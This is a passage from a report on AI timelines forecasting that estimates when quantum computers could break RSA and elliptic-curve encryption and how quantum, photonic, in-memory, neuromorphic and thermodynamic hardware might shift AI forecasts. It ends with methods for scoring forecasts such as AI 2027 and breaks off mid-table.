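Some sciences could gain more. Quantum Frontiers gives the example of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, which may keep only one in 100,000 events because it can't store the rest. A quantum computer could in principle learn from all of them, but it would have to process them as fast as they arrive. At a petabyte an hour, or 280 gigabytes a second, a computer that processed one sample per millisecond would need each sample to contain 280 megabytes. Chemistry is a better candidate because it needs little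 input data and a single accurate answer is valuable.

Chemistry also offers the most plausible route to transformative AI. A narrow system can count as transformative, so a model that designed far better catalysts, batteries or drugs might qualify. Quantum data would help such a model arrive sooner only if inaccurate energies were the bottleneck. In many projects, making and testing a material takes longer than calculating its properties.

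General AI systems could benefit indirectly by using a quantum computer as a tool, as Tomašev's team also mentions. A language model working on a new catalyst could request a quantum calculation, just as it now runs code. This would improve its work in chemistry but not in AI research.

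## Estimating when large quantum computers will exist

Forecasters can predict quantum computers much as they predict AI from compute, by measuring today's machines, working out what a particular job requires and projecting how fast the gap will close. Four quantities describe a machine: the number of physical qubits, how often they make errors, how many physical qubits are needed to build one logical qubit, and how fast logical operations run. The usual benchmark job is breaking encryption, because researchers have estimated its requirements more carefully than those of any other use.

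*Forecasting timelines of quantum computing* (2022) tracks the number of physical qubits and their gate errors, and uses a machine that can break RSA-2048 encryption as its milestone. Projecting the two measures separately is a weakness, because designers often accept worse qubits to get more of them.

### From noisy qubits to reliable ones

The error rate and the number of physical qubits per logical qubit are closely linked. A code's distance, d, is the smallest number of physical errors that can change the stored information without the checks noticing. Below the error threshold, raising the distance by 2 divides the logical error rate by a roughly constant factor, Λ:

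error at distance d = error at distance d₀ / Λ^((d − d₀)/2).

The best measurement of Λ comes from Helios, a machine with 98 trapped ions built by Quantinuum. In October, at distance 7, one logical qubit made of 37 physical qubits had about five errors per million rounds of checks, and each step in distance had cut errors about 12-fold, according to The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026). To reach one error in a trillion, the rate would have to fall another 5-million-fold, which takes about six more steps, to a distance of 19 or 21. This colour code uses (3d² + 1)/4 physical qubits, so each logical qubit would need 271 to 331. That agrees with Quantinuum's projection of 100 such logical qubits from about 30,000 physical ones. But the estimate extrapolates far beyond the three sizes Quantinuum tested, and it covers only storing information. In a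 simple operation between two logical qubits, errors were about ten times more common.

### The machines of late 2026

Google's superconducting chip Willow had 772 errors per million rounds in comparable tests, according to Live Science's *A new record in quantum error correction*. Neutral-atom machines hold single atoms in place with laser light. Harvard Gazette's *A potential quantum leap* (2025) reports that a Harvard-led team ran error correction below the threshold on 448 atoms. Other groups have trapped 6,100 atoms at once but did not compute anything with them.

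| | Superconducting | Trapped ion | Neutral atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical qubits | 105 (Willow) | 98 (Helios) | 448 |
| Logical errors per million rounds | 772 | 5 | No comparable figure |
| Physical qubits per logical qubit | About 100 | 10 to 37 | About 4 for storage, in designs only |
| Time per Toffoli gate, in published designs | 25 microseconds | Roughly 25 to 60 milliseconds | 250 milliseconds |

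The last row explains why nobody can rank these machines by error rate alone. Superconducting circuits are thousands of times faster than atoms or ions, but they stay where the factory put them. Atoms and ions can move around, so any qubit can interact with any other, which allows much more compact codes. (The trapped-ion time is inferred from an estimate by the company IonQ that breaking a 256-bit key would take 26 days. Published circuits for that attack use about 40 to 90 million Toffoli gates.)

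Logical qubits also have to keep working through a long computation. In July, IBM and the University of Chicago encoded 70 logical qubits and ran 2,415 two-qubit operations and 468 T gates, with error rates ten times lower than the physical qubits had (IBM, 2026). T gates are the most resource-intensive basic operation in most designs. A Toffoli gate takes about four to seven of them, so 468 would be enough for roughly 100 Toffoli gates, while one run of the best-known attack on RSA-2048 needs about 700 million.

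### The falling cost of breaking a key

RSA is secure only while nobody can factor a certain large number, often 2,048 bits long. In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that does this efficiently by looking for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, it can use the remainders left when successive powers of 7 are divided by 15. These are 7, 4, 13 and 1, repeating in that order, so the period is 4. Half the period is 2, and 7² leaves a remainder of 4. Subtracting 1 from that remainder and adding 1 to it gives 3 and 5, the factors of 15. For a 2,048-bit number, the period is far too long to find by listing remainders. A quantum computer instead calculates the remainders for a superposition of exponents, then makes the amplitudes interfere so that a measurement gives information about the period.

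In 2012 researchers thought factoring a 2048-bit RSA integer would take a billion physical qubits, according to Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring*. Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, lowered the estimate to 20 million. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, lowered it to under a million, with a running time of under a week. He kept the 2019 paper's physical assumptions, including one error per 1,000 gates and a round of error checks every microsecond, so the reduction since 2019 comes entirely from better algorithms and error correction. From 2012 to 2025 the estimate fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

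Gidney combined three recent ideas:

- Approximate arithmetic works on small pieces of the calculation instead of the whole 2,048-bit number. It cuts the logical qubits from over 6,000 to about 1,400.
- A denser code stores idle logical qubits in 430 physical qubits each. Active ones take 1,352.
- A cheaper way to prepare magic states leaves more of the machine free.

The total is 897,864 physical qubits: 1,280 idle logical qubits × 430, plus 131 active ones × 1,352, plus a working area of 126 × 1,352. A 12-hour run with 1,600 logical qubits and a million rounds a second gives about 7 × 10¹³ chances for an error, so Gidney requires an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ per logical qubit per round. At that rate, 93% of runs finish without an error.

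Gidney saw no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten without changing the physical assumptions, but within a year other researchers had changed them. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the mobility of atoms to pack 1,480 logical qubits into a block of 5,278 physical ones. It also considers elliptic-curve keys, which protect Bitcoin and much internet traffic. These keys are easier for a quantum computer to break because they need only 256 bits for similar security against ordinary computers. Google's *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) had just estimated that breaking such a key would take half a million superconducting qubits and tens of minutes. Cain's method needs as few as 10,000 atoms, or 26,000 for a faster version. The abstract gives the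 faster version's running time as "just a few days", but the calculation in the paper comes to 10 days.

*Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, October 2026) gives the lowest estimate yet of the number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048, about 23,000. Cat qubits are superconducting circuits that on their own suppress bit flips, one of the two main kinds of error, so the error-correcting code has to correct only the other kind. The estimate assumes that a qubit goes about 100 years between bit flips, far longer than anyone has measured. With one hour between bit flips, the machine would need about 45,000 qubits. Most of the team works for Alice & Bob, a company that is developing cat qubits.

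### Fewer qubits for longer runs

The last column below multiplies qubits by running time, to separate real savings from trades of one for the other.

| Estimate | Key | Physical qubits | Running time | Qubit-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | 6.7 million |
| Gidney | RSA-2048 | 0.9 million | 5 days | 4.5 million |
| Cain and colleagues | RSA-2048 | 102,000 | 97 days | 9.9 million |
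| Pappalardo and colleagues | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.1 days | 71,000 |
| Cain and colleagues, compact | 256-bit curve | 11,961 | 264 days | 3.2 million |
| Cain and colleagues, fast | 256-bit curve | 26,000 | 10 days | 260,000 |
| Pappalardo and colleagues | 256-bit curve | 29,588 | 1 hour | 1,300 |

Gidney cut the number of qubits 22-fold but cut qubit-days (qubits multiplied by days of running time) by only a third, so most of the saving came from letting the attack run longer. That trade is useful because builders are short of qubits, but it gets worse as machines shrink. Pappalardo's team could use 6% fewer qubits on RSA-2048, but the attack would take 2.6 times as long. The 10,000-qubit machine in Cain's title is an extreme case, because it would take two to three years to break one key.

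A long run is also harder to complete, since one logical error can ruin it. Guang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?*, therefore split the attack on a Bitcoin key into 102 short runs and combine the results on an ordinary computer. The largest run, measured as logical qubits times Toffoli gates, is 3.87 times smaller than in a standard attack, so the machine can tolerate a higher error rate, but the total work is 8.79 times as much. They also prove that splitting alone, with the kind of runs they study, could have made the largest run at most 1.86 times smaller within their budget, and the rest of the reduction came from more efficient circuits.

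### What companies promise

*Quantum computers to break our codes faster than expected* (Costello, 2026) reports that IBM hopes to have a fault-tolerant system by 2029. Quantinuum (2026) gives the same year for its planned machine, Apollo. *The Quantum Clock Just Jumped Forward* (In Bitcoin We Trust, 2026) reports that IonQ is aiming for 20,000 physical and 1,600 logical qubits by 2028. A fault-tolerant computer may still be too small to break RSA. Only IonQ's target specifies enough logical qubits to do so, and they would also have to be reliable enough for hundreds of millions of gates.

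Roadmaps have a mixed record at best. In early 2024, the neutral-atom company QuEra said it would launch a machine with 10 logical qubits that year and one with 10,000 physical qubits in 2026 (Live Science, *World's 1st fault-tolerant quantum computer launching this year*, 2024). In March 2026, Cain and colleagues wrote that the most advanced processors still had a few hundred physical qubits.

### What experts expect

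In the longest-running survey, reported in Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, 26 experts estimated how likely it is that someone will build a quantum computer able to factor a 2,048-bit RSA number in under 24 hours. The average probability is 28–49% within ten years and 51–70% within fifteen. Each expert chose a probability range, so the lower figures average the low ends of those ranges and the higher figures average the high ends. A year earlier, the ten-year average was 14–34%.

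That jump may be partly noise. PostQuantum's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (2026) points out that the number of respondents has fallen from 37 to 26 in two years and that one answer covers everything from 30% to 70%, so a few people changing their minds can move the average a lot. Nobody can score the ten-year answers until 2029, a decade after the first survey. The experts also answered before the estimates of 2026 appeared. On the other hand, the 24-hour limit excludes every RSA-2048 design in the table except the one from 2019, so a machine could break RSA years before it met the survey's definition. (Pappalardo's team does describe a version that would qualify, with 610,530 qubits and a running time of 75 minutes.)

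Individual forecasts fall in the same period. In 2023 the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein gave a 50% chance that a publicly known quantum computer would break RSA-2048 by 2032, and a 50% chance that a secret one would by 2029, according to Bernstein (2026). Project Eleven (2026), a company that sells protection against quantum attacks, uses a model with a baseline of 2033 and scenarios from 2030 to 2042.

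### What forecasting platforms show

Metaculus' *When will a quantum computer running Shor's algorithm (or a similar one)* is about when a quantum computer will first factor one of the RSA numbers, a published list of factoring challenges. The median forecast from 136 people is March 2035. Earlier, when 99 people had answered, the median was May 2039, with an interquartile range of 2032 to 2053. Any number on the list counts, and the smallest has about 330 bits, so this should happen before the event in the expert survey.

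A simple projection shows why the dates are so uncertain. Suppose machines with good qubits have about 100 today and that number doubles every year. They would reach 26,000 qubits in 8 years and a million in 13. If the million-qubit requirement also kept falling 1.7-fold a year, the gap between the number available and the number required would shrink 3.4-fold a year and close in seven and a half years. The doubling is not guaranteed, and IonQ assumes much faster growth in its roadmap.

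Recht (2026), in *Cryptopocalypse*, is unimpressed by this because engineers have never factored a number larger than 15 with a quantum computer. But factoring records are a poor measure of progress at this stage, because quantum computers can't factor numbers of useful size until error correction works at scale, and after that they may reach those sizes quickly. Pappalardo and colleagues suggest that solving a related 512-bit problem, which would take about 6,700 cat qubits and 21 minutes, would be a better early sign.

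It seems reasonable to put even odds on a quantum computer being able to break RSA-2048 by about 2035, and elliptic-curve cryptography a year or two earlier. A secret programme could be further ahead. Official deadlines aren't forecasts, though people often quote them as such. Gidney, for example, supports the proposal by the US standards agency NIST to phase out vulnerable encryption after 2030, but says he doesn't expect a large enough machine by then.

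### Why a code-breaking machine wouldn't speed up AI training

Gidney's machine would complete one Toffoli gate every 25 microseconds, or 40,000 a second. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes roughly 250 of these gates, so the machine could do about 160 multiplications a second, while a single H100 does over 10¹⁴. The five-day attack on RSA would use enough gates for 26 million multiplications, which an H100 finishes in under a microsecond.

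The machine can still break RSA because Shor's algorithm needs exponentially fewer steps than any known classical method, and its input and output are each at most 256 bytes long. Training lacks these advantages, and a quantum computer would overtake ordinary training only at sizes far beyond any planned machine. A code-breaking computer would have more than enough logical qubits for the 60-qubit learning result, but that result reduces the memory needed rather than the time.

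### How AI helps to build quantum computers

AI already helps with error correction. After each round of checks, a program called a decoder, running on an ordinary computer, has to work out which errors most likely caused the results. On a superconducting machine, it has to keep up with about a million rounds a second. Google DeepMind's AlphaQubit, a neural network, decoded the surface code with nearly the best possible accuracy, but only up to intermediate sizes. Tomašev and colleagues report that AlphaQubit 2 handles larger codes, processes a round in less than a microsecond on average, and also works on colour codes, which had lacked good fast decoders. Quantinuum says its architecture includes AI decoders too, but doesn't say how much they contributed to the record on Helios.

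Better decoders also widen the choice of codes, because designers usually avoid codes that nobody can decode quickly. Tomašev's team cites Cain's paper as an example of using AI agents to search for new codes. A candidate has to store many logical qubits, tolerate many errors and suit practical hardware, so there are too many combinations to try by hand.

Agents have improved the attack circuits as well. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender et al., 2026) describes a public contest in which more than 100 people and their AI agents redesigned the main step in breaking a Bitcoin key. A program checked every entry, and anyone could build on the best one. By late July, the best score, measured as logical qubits multiplied by Toffoli gates, had fallen 86%. The starting circuit was easy to beat, but the best score was also less than half that of the circuit Google reported in March. That comparison is approximate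 because the two circuits don't do exactly the same job.

Tomašev and colleagues say that AI-designed codes could bring useful logical qubits sooner, but they call this speculative and don't estimate how many years it would save. If qubit numbers double every year, halving the number required brings the date forward by one year, and a tenfold cut brings it forward by a little over three. A tenfold cut from AI alone seems optimistic, because people would have found some of the same savings and because the hardware still needs better lasers, wiring and fabrication. A fair guess is that AI of today's ability would bring the date forward by one or two years. More capable AI might bring it forward much further, and it could arrive early enough to do so. The AI Futures Project's August medians for an Automated Coder (AC) ranged from late 2027 to early 2030, several years before most forecasts for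 breaking RSA.

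## Adding new hardware to a forecast

A quantum computer that breaks encryption in the 2030s would change an AI forecast only if it also sped up AI development. The same goes for other unusual hardware, such as chips that compute with light. To include any of it in a forecast, a forecaster needs four estimates:

1. When developers could use the hardware at the scale of a frontier training run.
2. What share of the AI workload it would speed up.
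3. How much it would speed up that share, compared with ordinary chips of the same year at the same price.
4. How likely it is to work out that way.

The second and third estimates together give k, the factor by which the hardware raises effective compute.

### How far a one-off gain moves the date

Suppose effective compute starts at E₀ and grows g-fold a year, and the event requires R. Developers get there after T years, where

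E₀ × g^T = R, so T = ln(R/E₀) / ln(g).

Hardware that multiplies effective compute by k leaves ordinary growth to supply only R/k. The wait shrinks by

ln(k) / ln(g) years.

If training compute grows 3- to 5-fold a year and methods improve 4-fold a year, the combined yearly growth factor, g, is between 12 and 20. At g = 15, a tenfold gain equals ln(10)/ln(15) = 0.85 years of growth, or about ten months.

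Hardware that arrives after the event doesn't change its date. Hardware that arrives shortly before can bring the event forward only as far as the hardware's own arrival. If H is the number of years until the hardware is in use, the shift is the smaller of ln(k)/ln(g) and T − H, or zero if H is greater than T. Developers have to install the machines and complete a training run on them, so H probably extends to about a year after the product launch.

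A given hardware gain brings the forecast date forward by more years when compute is growing slowly. Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 2.5-fold a year after 2025, and at that rate a tenfold gain brings the date forward by two and a half years. People who expect transformative AI around 2045 usually assume slower growth, so new hardware has more time to arrive and changes their date more. This calculation applies only if compute limits progress. If developers are waiting for data or for the results of slow experiments, the shift is smaller.

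The third estimate is easy to get wrong because inventors compare their designs with today's chips. GPU performance per dollar improves about 1.49-fold a year. A device that beats today's GPUs tenfold but ships in five years will compete with GPUs that are 7.3 times better. Its advantage will then be 1.4-fold, worth about six weeks at g = 15.

Many of the advertised gains from new hardware are in energy use, which is a small part of the cost of computing. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour its electricity costs about 6 cents an hour, compared with a rental price of around $2. Energy savings matter more when a developer has money for more chips but can't get the power to run them.

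### Amdahl's law

New hardware rarely speeds up a whole workload. Aifer, Belateche and colleagues (2025), in *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs*, apply a standard rule called Amdahl's law to this problem. If the new hardware takes over a share x of the running time and does that part s times faster, the overall gain is

k = 1 / ((1 − x) + x/s).

However large s is, k can't exceed 1/(1 − x). Speeding up half the work without limit makes the whole job at most twice as fast.

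| Share sped up (x) | Speed-up of that share (s) | Overall gain (k) | Shift at g = 15 | Shift at g = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 1.8 | 2.6 months | 8 months |
| 50% | Unlimited | 2 | 3 months | 9 months |
| 90% | 10 | 5.3 | 7 months | 22 months |
| 90% | Unlimited | 10 | 10 months | 30 months |
| 99% | Unlimited | 100 | 20 months | 60 months |

The share of the computation that new hardware speeds up matters more than the size of the speed-up. Aifer and his co-authors, several of whom work at the chip company Normal Computing, point out that researchers can increase that share by redesigning their algorithms. Transformers suit GPUs so well partly because researchers had GPUs when they chose which ideas to pursue. But redesigning algorithms for a new device takes time and may produce worse models.

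### The dispute over quantum computing

*Quantum + AI = Quantum AI* (Spiropulu and Neven, 2026) makes the most ambitious case for a large effect. Maria Spiropulu is a physicist at Caltech, and Hartmut Neven founded Google's quantum AI lab. They consider a network with n weights that learns from n examples. Ordinary training that goes through the examples t times takes about t × n² steps. They cite a proposed quantum algorithm that would take n + t × log(n) steps, where the first n is for loading the data into quantum random-access memory (QRAM). They acknowledge that how to build error-corrected QRAM is still an open question.

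The slow operations matter a lot for a model like DeepSeek-V3, whose ordinary training took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations on 14.8 trillion tokens. If loading takes one step per token, the quantum method needs at most 2 × 10¹¹ times fewer steps. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a quantum computer performs 10¹³ times fewer operations for the same money, so if loading runs at quantum speed, the quantum method costs about 45 times as much. Spiropulu and Neven suggest loading the data once and training many models on it, which would break even at around 45 models. Reading out the weights would still be a problem.

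They also have arguments that don't depend on this algorithm. One is the value of quantum training data for chemistry. Another is that quantum links might reduce traffic between distant data centres during training. They also point out that quantum neural networks are hard to judge before anyone can test them at a useful size. This is a good reason not to put the probability of success at zero, but it gives no reason to expect success by a particular year.

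Their most general argument is that the most advanced AI will eventually use the most powerful operations that physics allows. They predict that AI will have become quantum AI by the field's hundredth anniversary, which is 2056 if counted from the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave the field its name. A reader could accept this prediction without changing a forecast of 2027 or 2045.

Sevilla was more cautious in *Quantum Computing*, a report he wrote for philanthropists soon after Google's 2019 claim of "quantum supremacy". It builds on his work with Pablo Moreno, then a doctoral student in quantum computing. They treated a quantum computer as a black box that runs known algorithms faster, so it would act like extra computing power but wouldn't give researchers new ideas about AI. Sevilla thought the most likely outcome was a quadratic speed-up on general optimisation problems, with some chance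 of an exponential one for a narrow class of problems. He concluded that this could affect AI timelines but didn't estimate by how much. As evidence against a large effect, he noted that the brain doesn't seem to use quantum speed-ups, so they may be hard to exploit or not very useful for general intelligence.

Later work has weakened even the case for a quadratic speed-up, because error correction slows quantum computers so much that they would overtake ordinary ones only on very large problems. Grover's algorithm also gains little from additional machines. Dividing a search among 100 quantum computers makes it only 10 times faster, compared with 100 times for ordinary chips.

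Others expect little commercial use soon. The consultancy Gartner (2026) predicts that quantum computing for AI will remain in research and development through 2030. According to *How quantum technologies could open new frontiers for AI*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, experts don't expect widespread commercial use of quantum machine learning within a decade. Neither forecast rules out earlier use by a single well-funded lab.

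### Quantum computing in two forecasts

The next table shows the results of the procedure for two sets of inputs. The inputs are guesses, chosen to cover most of the range a reasonable person might defend. The 2045 forecast assumes that effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year.

| | Sceptical | Favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Usable for AI training | 2050 | 2035 |
| Share of work sped up | 10% | 90% |
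| Speed-up of that share | 2 | Unlimited |
| Overall gain (k) | 1.05 | 10 |
| Probability | 1% | 10% |
| Shift in a 2027 forecast | None | None |
| Shift in a 2045 forecast, if it works | None | 30 months |
| The same, multiplied by the probability | None | 3 months |

The favourable column is generous because it puts AI training on quantum computers in the year when the chance of one breaking RSA-2048 reaches about 50%, though useful training would need a far larger and faster machine. If effective compute still grew 15-fold a year, the 30 months would fall to 10 and the average would fall to one month.

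No plausible quantum speed-up would affect the 2027 forecast, because the quantum computers it would require don't exist. They probably won't exist even by April 2030, the date by which Kokotajlo gives a 90% chance of an Automated Coder.

For an event forecast for 2045, the result depends mostly on how likely a breakthrough is. If an algorithm like the one Spiropulu and Neven describe worked on all of training, ln(k)/ln(g) could come to decades, so the machine's arrival date would limit how far the event could move. A machine in 2035 would bring the event forward by ten years. A 1% chance of that adds about another month to the average shift, and a 10% chance would add a year. The resource estimates so far don't support a probability as high as 10%.

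### Chips that compute with light

A photonic chip represents numbers as properties of light, such as brightness, and multiplies them as the light passes through a grid of tiny components. In 2025 the company Lightmatter published the best measured result on real AI models. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* describes a processor that performs 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second on about 80 watts. The processor ran the image-recognition network ResNet and the language model BERT unmodified, with nearly the accuracy of 32-bit digital arithmetic. It also generated text with a small model, according to the company's *Building What Comes Next*.

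Science News' *New computer chips do math with light* calls Lightmatter's processor and one from a competitor, Lightelligence, a major leap for computing with light. But electronic chips still do more operations per joule. Lightmatter's processor does about 0.8 trillion, while an H100 from 2022 does about 1.4 trillion at its peak. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, list Google's latest TPU, a chip specialised for AI, at 2,307 trillion operations a second and about 600 watts, which is about 3.8 trillion operations per joule.

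The processor is also small, with four cores that each have a 128-by-128 grid. Physics World reports that the team thinks the grids could grow to 512 by 512. Four cores of that size would match one H100 at the present clock speed. If compute grew only threefold a year, a training run in 2028 would take 1.9 million H100s, and replacing them would take about 29 million of today's processors. *DxPTA* (2026) reports a 4.1-fold speed gain and a 15.2-fold energy saving over a GPU on an image model, but only for a proposed design.

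The main obstacles to photonic multiplication are signal conversion, memory and data movement. Patel and Singh say that converting signals between light and electronics uses most of the energy and chip area, and that the weights must stay in electronic memory because there is no practical optical memory. Lightmatter itself says that moving data takes at least as much time and energy as the computation. If so, by Amdahl's law, even perfect photonic multiplication would give at most a twofold gain, equivalent to three months at g = 15.

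Lightmatter now concentrates on using light to connect chips, which might do more for training. Chips in large training runs reach about 30% of their peak speed, so a developer that eliminated all the waste would run its chips 3.3 times as fast, a gain worth about five months. Faster links could recover only part of that gain, because slow communication causes some of the waste but not all of it.

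### Computing inside the memory

A chip normally has to read every active weight from memory to generate a token, and it spends much of its time waiting for this data. From Nvidia's A100 to its B200, peak computing speed rose about sevenfold but memory bandwidth only fourfold, so the wait has become a bigger problem. In-memory chips do the arithmetic where the weights are stored. In the analogue version, each memory cell stores a weight as an electrical conductance. A voltage across the cell produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and the currents from many cells add up on a shared wire, so the circuit multiplies and adds without moving the weights.

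Patel and Singh collect verified workload results, but none are from an analogue electronic chip of this kind. The nearest are from digital versions, which put small processors beside ordinary memory cells. A prototype from the memory maker SK Hynix generated about 330 tokens a second with a language model of 6.7 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 13.4 gigabytes. An H100 GPU can read its memory at 3.35 terabytes a second, so for one user it could generate at most 250 tokens a second. The limit for a B200, from the next generation, is about 600. The prototype is therefore faster than the H100's theoretical limit but slower than the B200's, and it uses several chips.

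Analogue circuits have additional problems. Their results are noisy, the system has to convert them into digital numbers, and no two chips behave exactly alike. Engineers keep working on analogue circuits because neural networks tolerate noise well. But Aifer and colleagues warn that settings optimised in a simulation often fail on the physical device, and training a model on the device is harder than running one there.

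Even a perfect in-memory chip would mostly help with running models, because ordinary training reuses each weight for many tokens at once and so spends less time waiting for memory. Running models faster could still help research. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and research, so if serving needed no compute, the amount available for research would double. Reinforcement learning would benefit more directly, since developers use much of its compute to run the model and generate attempts.

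### Neuromorphic chips

Neuromorphic chips are modelled on the brain. Their artificial neurons keep their own memory and exchange brief pulses called spikes, so a neuron uses little energy when it isn't sending any. The strongest measured result is from IBM's NorthPole, which was up to five times as energy-efficient as an H100 at recognising images. NorthPole keeps memory beside computation but doesn't strictly use spikes.

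Patel and Singh cite SpikeGPT, a spiking language model with up to 216 million parameters that reportedly used about five times less energy. Ordinary chips could match that gain in about five years of normal progress, since their peak operations per joule rose 2.7-fold between the H100 in 2022 and Google's TPU in late 2025. The largest spiking language models are still a hundred to a thousand times smaller than the models companies deploy.

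Neuromorphic machines can be large. Intel's Hala Point has 1.15 billion neurons across 1,152 chips. But developers lack a good way to train big spiking models. Spikes are all-or-nothing, so gradient descent doesn't work on them directly. Developers can instead convert an ordinary network into a spiking one, but the converted network usually needs many time steps to approximate each of the original's outputs.

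### Thermodynamic chips

Thermodynamic chips use random electrical noise instead of suppressing it. Z1, a chip from the start-up Extropic, has about 270,000 probabilistic bits. Each bit keeps switching between two values, with odds that depend on its neighbours. Averaging many readings gives a number, much as tossing a coin many times gives an estimate of its bias.

Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) describes language models built for this chip and estimates an energy saving of more than 100-fold over GPUs. Extropic calculates that Z1 does its operations with about a thousandth of a GPU's energy, but that its models need about ten times as much training compute as GPT-2 for the same prediction error. Extropic extrapolated the factor of ten from runs of about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to a scale of nearly 10²⁰ FLOP. The results leave out the loss of accuracy from representing the model's intermediate values with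 so few bits.

The saving applies to running a model, but training such a model on ordinary chips would take ten times the compute, which would delay a compute-limited date by ten months at g = 15. The difficulty is that each bit on Z1 connects to only 16 others, while a Transformer's layers connect everything to everything.

The larger claims are based on smaller tasks. *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* (2025) estimates that the hardware, if built, would have an energy advantage of more than 10 million times for recognising handwritten digits. In *The thermodynamic freedom of a thermodynamic computer* (2026), Whitelam simulated a machine that did as well as a simple neural network on a standard classification task. Aifer and colleagues report measurements from a related device, which solved a type of optimisation problem with 1,440 variables over 1,000 times faster than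 an ordinary processor. That isn't an AI workload, though, and such prototypes often lose their advantage on larger problems because loading and reading the data takes too long.

### What these chips add to a forecast

None of these chips could supply a frontier training run in 2027, so they don't change a forecast centred on that year. The table applies the procedure to the 2045 forecast, again assuming growth of 2.5-fold a year and using rough guesses for the inputs. The average shift already includes the probability.

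| Hardware | Usable at scale | Share of work | Speed-up of that share | Probability | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photonic processors | 2032 | 50% | 10 | 20% | 1.6 months |
| Digital processing in memory | 2028 | 30% | 3 | 50% | 1.5 months |
| Analogue in-memory | 2035 | 50% | 10 | 10% | 0.8 months |
| Thermodynamic | 2035 | 50% | 100 | 5% | 0.4 months |
| Neuromorphic | 2038 | 50% | 5 | 5% | 0.3 months |

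The shifts add up to less than five months, and even that is too high because the technologies would compete to do the same work. Digital processing in memory ranks near the top despite only a threefold speed-up, because manufacturers already make it and it can work alongside GPUs.

A forecaster may also have counted some of these gains already. The 1.49-fold annual improvement in performance per dollar includes gains from past innovations, such as specialised AI chips and low-precision arithmetic. If that rate continued until 2045, performance per dollar would rise more than a thousandfold, which would probably require inventions as new as the devices in the table. A forecaster who assumes the trend will last that long would count those inventions twice by adding a separate gain for them.

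## Scoring a forecast and revising it

Nobody can fully score a forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) until one exists or the forecast year has passed. But most timelines forecasts also imply earlier trends, such as in benchmark scores, revenue and how much AI speeds up its developers, and anyone can check those now.

### Grades, calibration and pace

The usual grade for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect, and answering 50% every time earns 0.25. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) admits he gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by the end of 2027. AI solved one in September 2026, so he scores (0.07 − 1)² ≈ 0.86. That is a very poor score, but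 events with a 7% chance do happen, and one question can't show whether a forecaster is good.

Judging calibration requires many questions. If a forecaster gives 80% intervals, about 80% of the outcomes should fall inside them. The outcome fell inside Todd's interval in three of his five formal forecasts, and progress was much faster than he expected in the other two. If his were 80% intervals, a calibrated forecaster would capture three or fewer of five outcomes about a quarter of the time. The five questions also aren't independent, since the same burst of progress affects most of them.

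The most useful measure for a detailed scenario is pace, the time the scenario allowed for a change divided by the time the change took. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reached $500 billion in June. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months instead of two, so the pace was about a third.

### How AI 2027 has done

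In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that overall progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. The figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Grouping them by category first gave 58% to 66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They prefer the lower figures.

OpenAI's annualized revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at $20 billion against $18 billion. Coding benchmarks were far behind. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. Time horizons were at 66% of the pace of the published trajectory, which contained an error, but on pace with the intended one.

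Second Thoughts objects that the average hides the most important number, uplift, which is the speed-up that AI gives to its developers. Uplift had reached only 17% of the predicted level, while benchmarks and data-centre construction raised the average. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue has since overtaken the prediction. Revenue suggests that customers find the models useful, but it doesn't measure research speed.

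With more data, the authors raised their estimate of the overall pace to about 75% in July and to 70–90% in August. Dividing the scenario's waiting time by the pace gives a revised waiting time, and so a date. In *AI 2027*, AI takes over all coding at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year, 33 months after publication.

| Pace | Full coding automation | Superintelligence |
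|---|---|---|
| 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | Spring 2028 |

This assumes the pace stays constant. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved the dates in the first row to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

A pace below 100% also doesn't mean that the authors were too optimistic. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when the scenario came out, though 2027 was his single most likely year. His co-authors had later medians, and the post suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast outcome. If so, there was about an 80% chance that progress would be slower than the scenario.

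### Who underestimated progress

Todd compared forecasts by several groups with actual progress over the 18 months up to October 2026. The general public and superforecasters, the people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still predicted slower progress than occurred.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
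|---|---|---|
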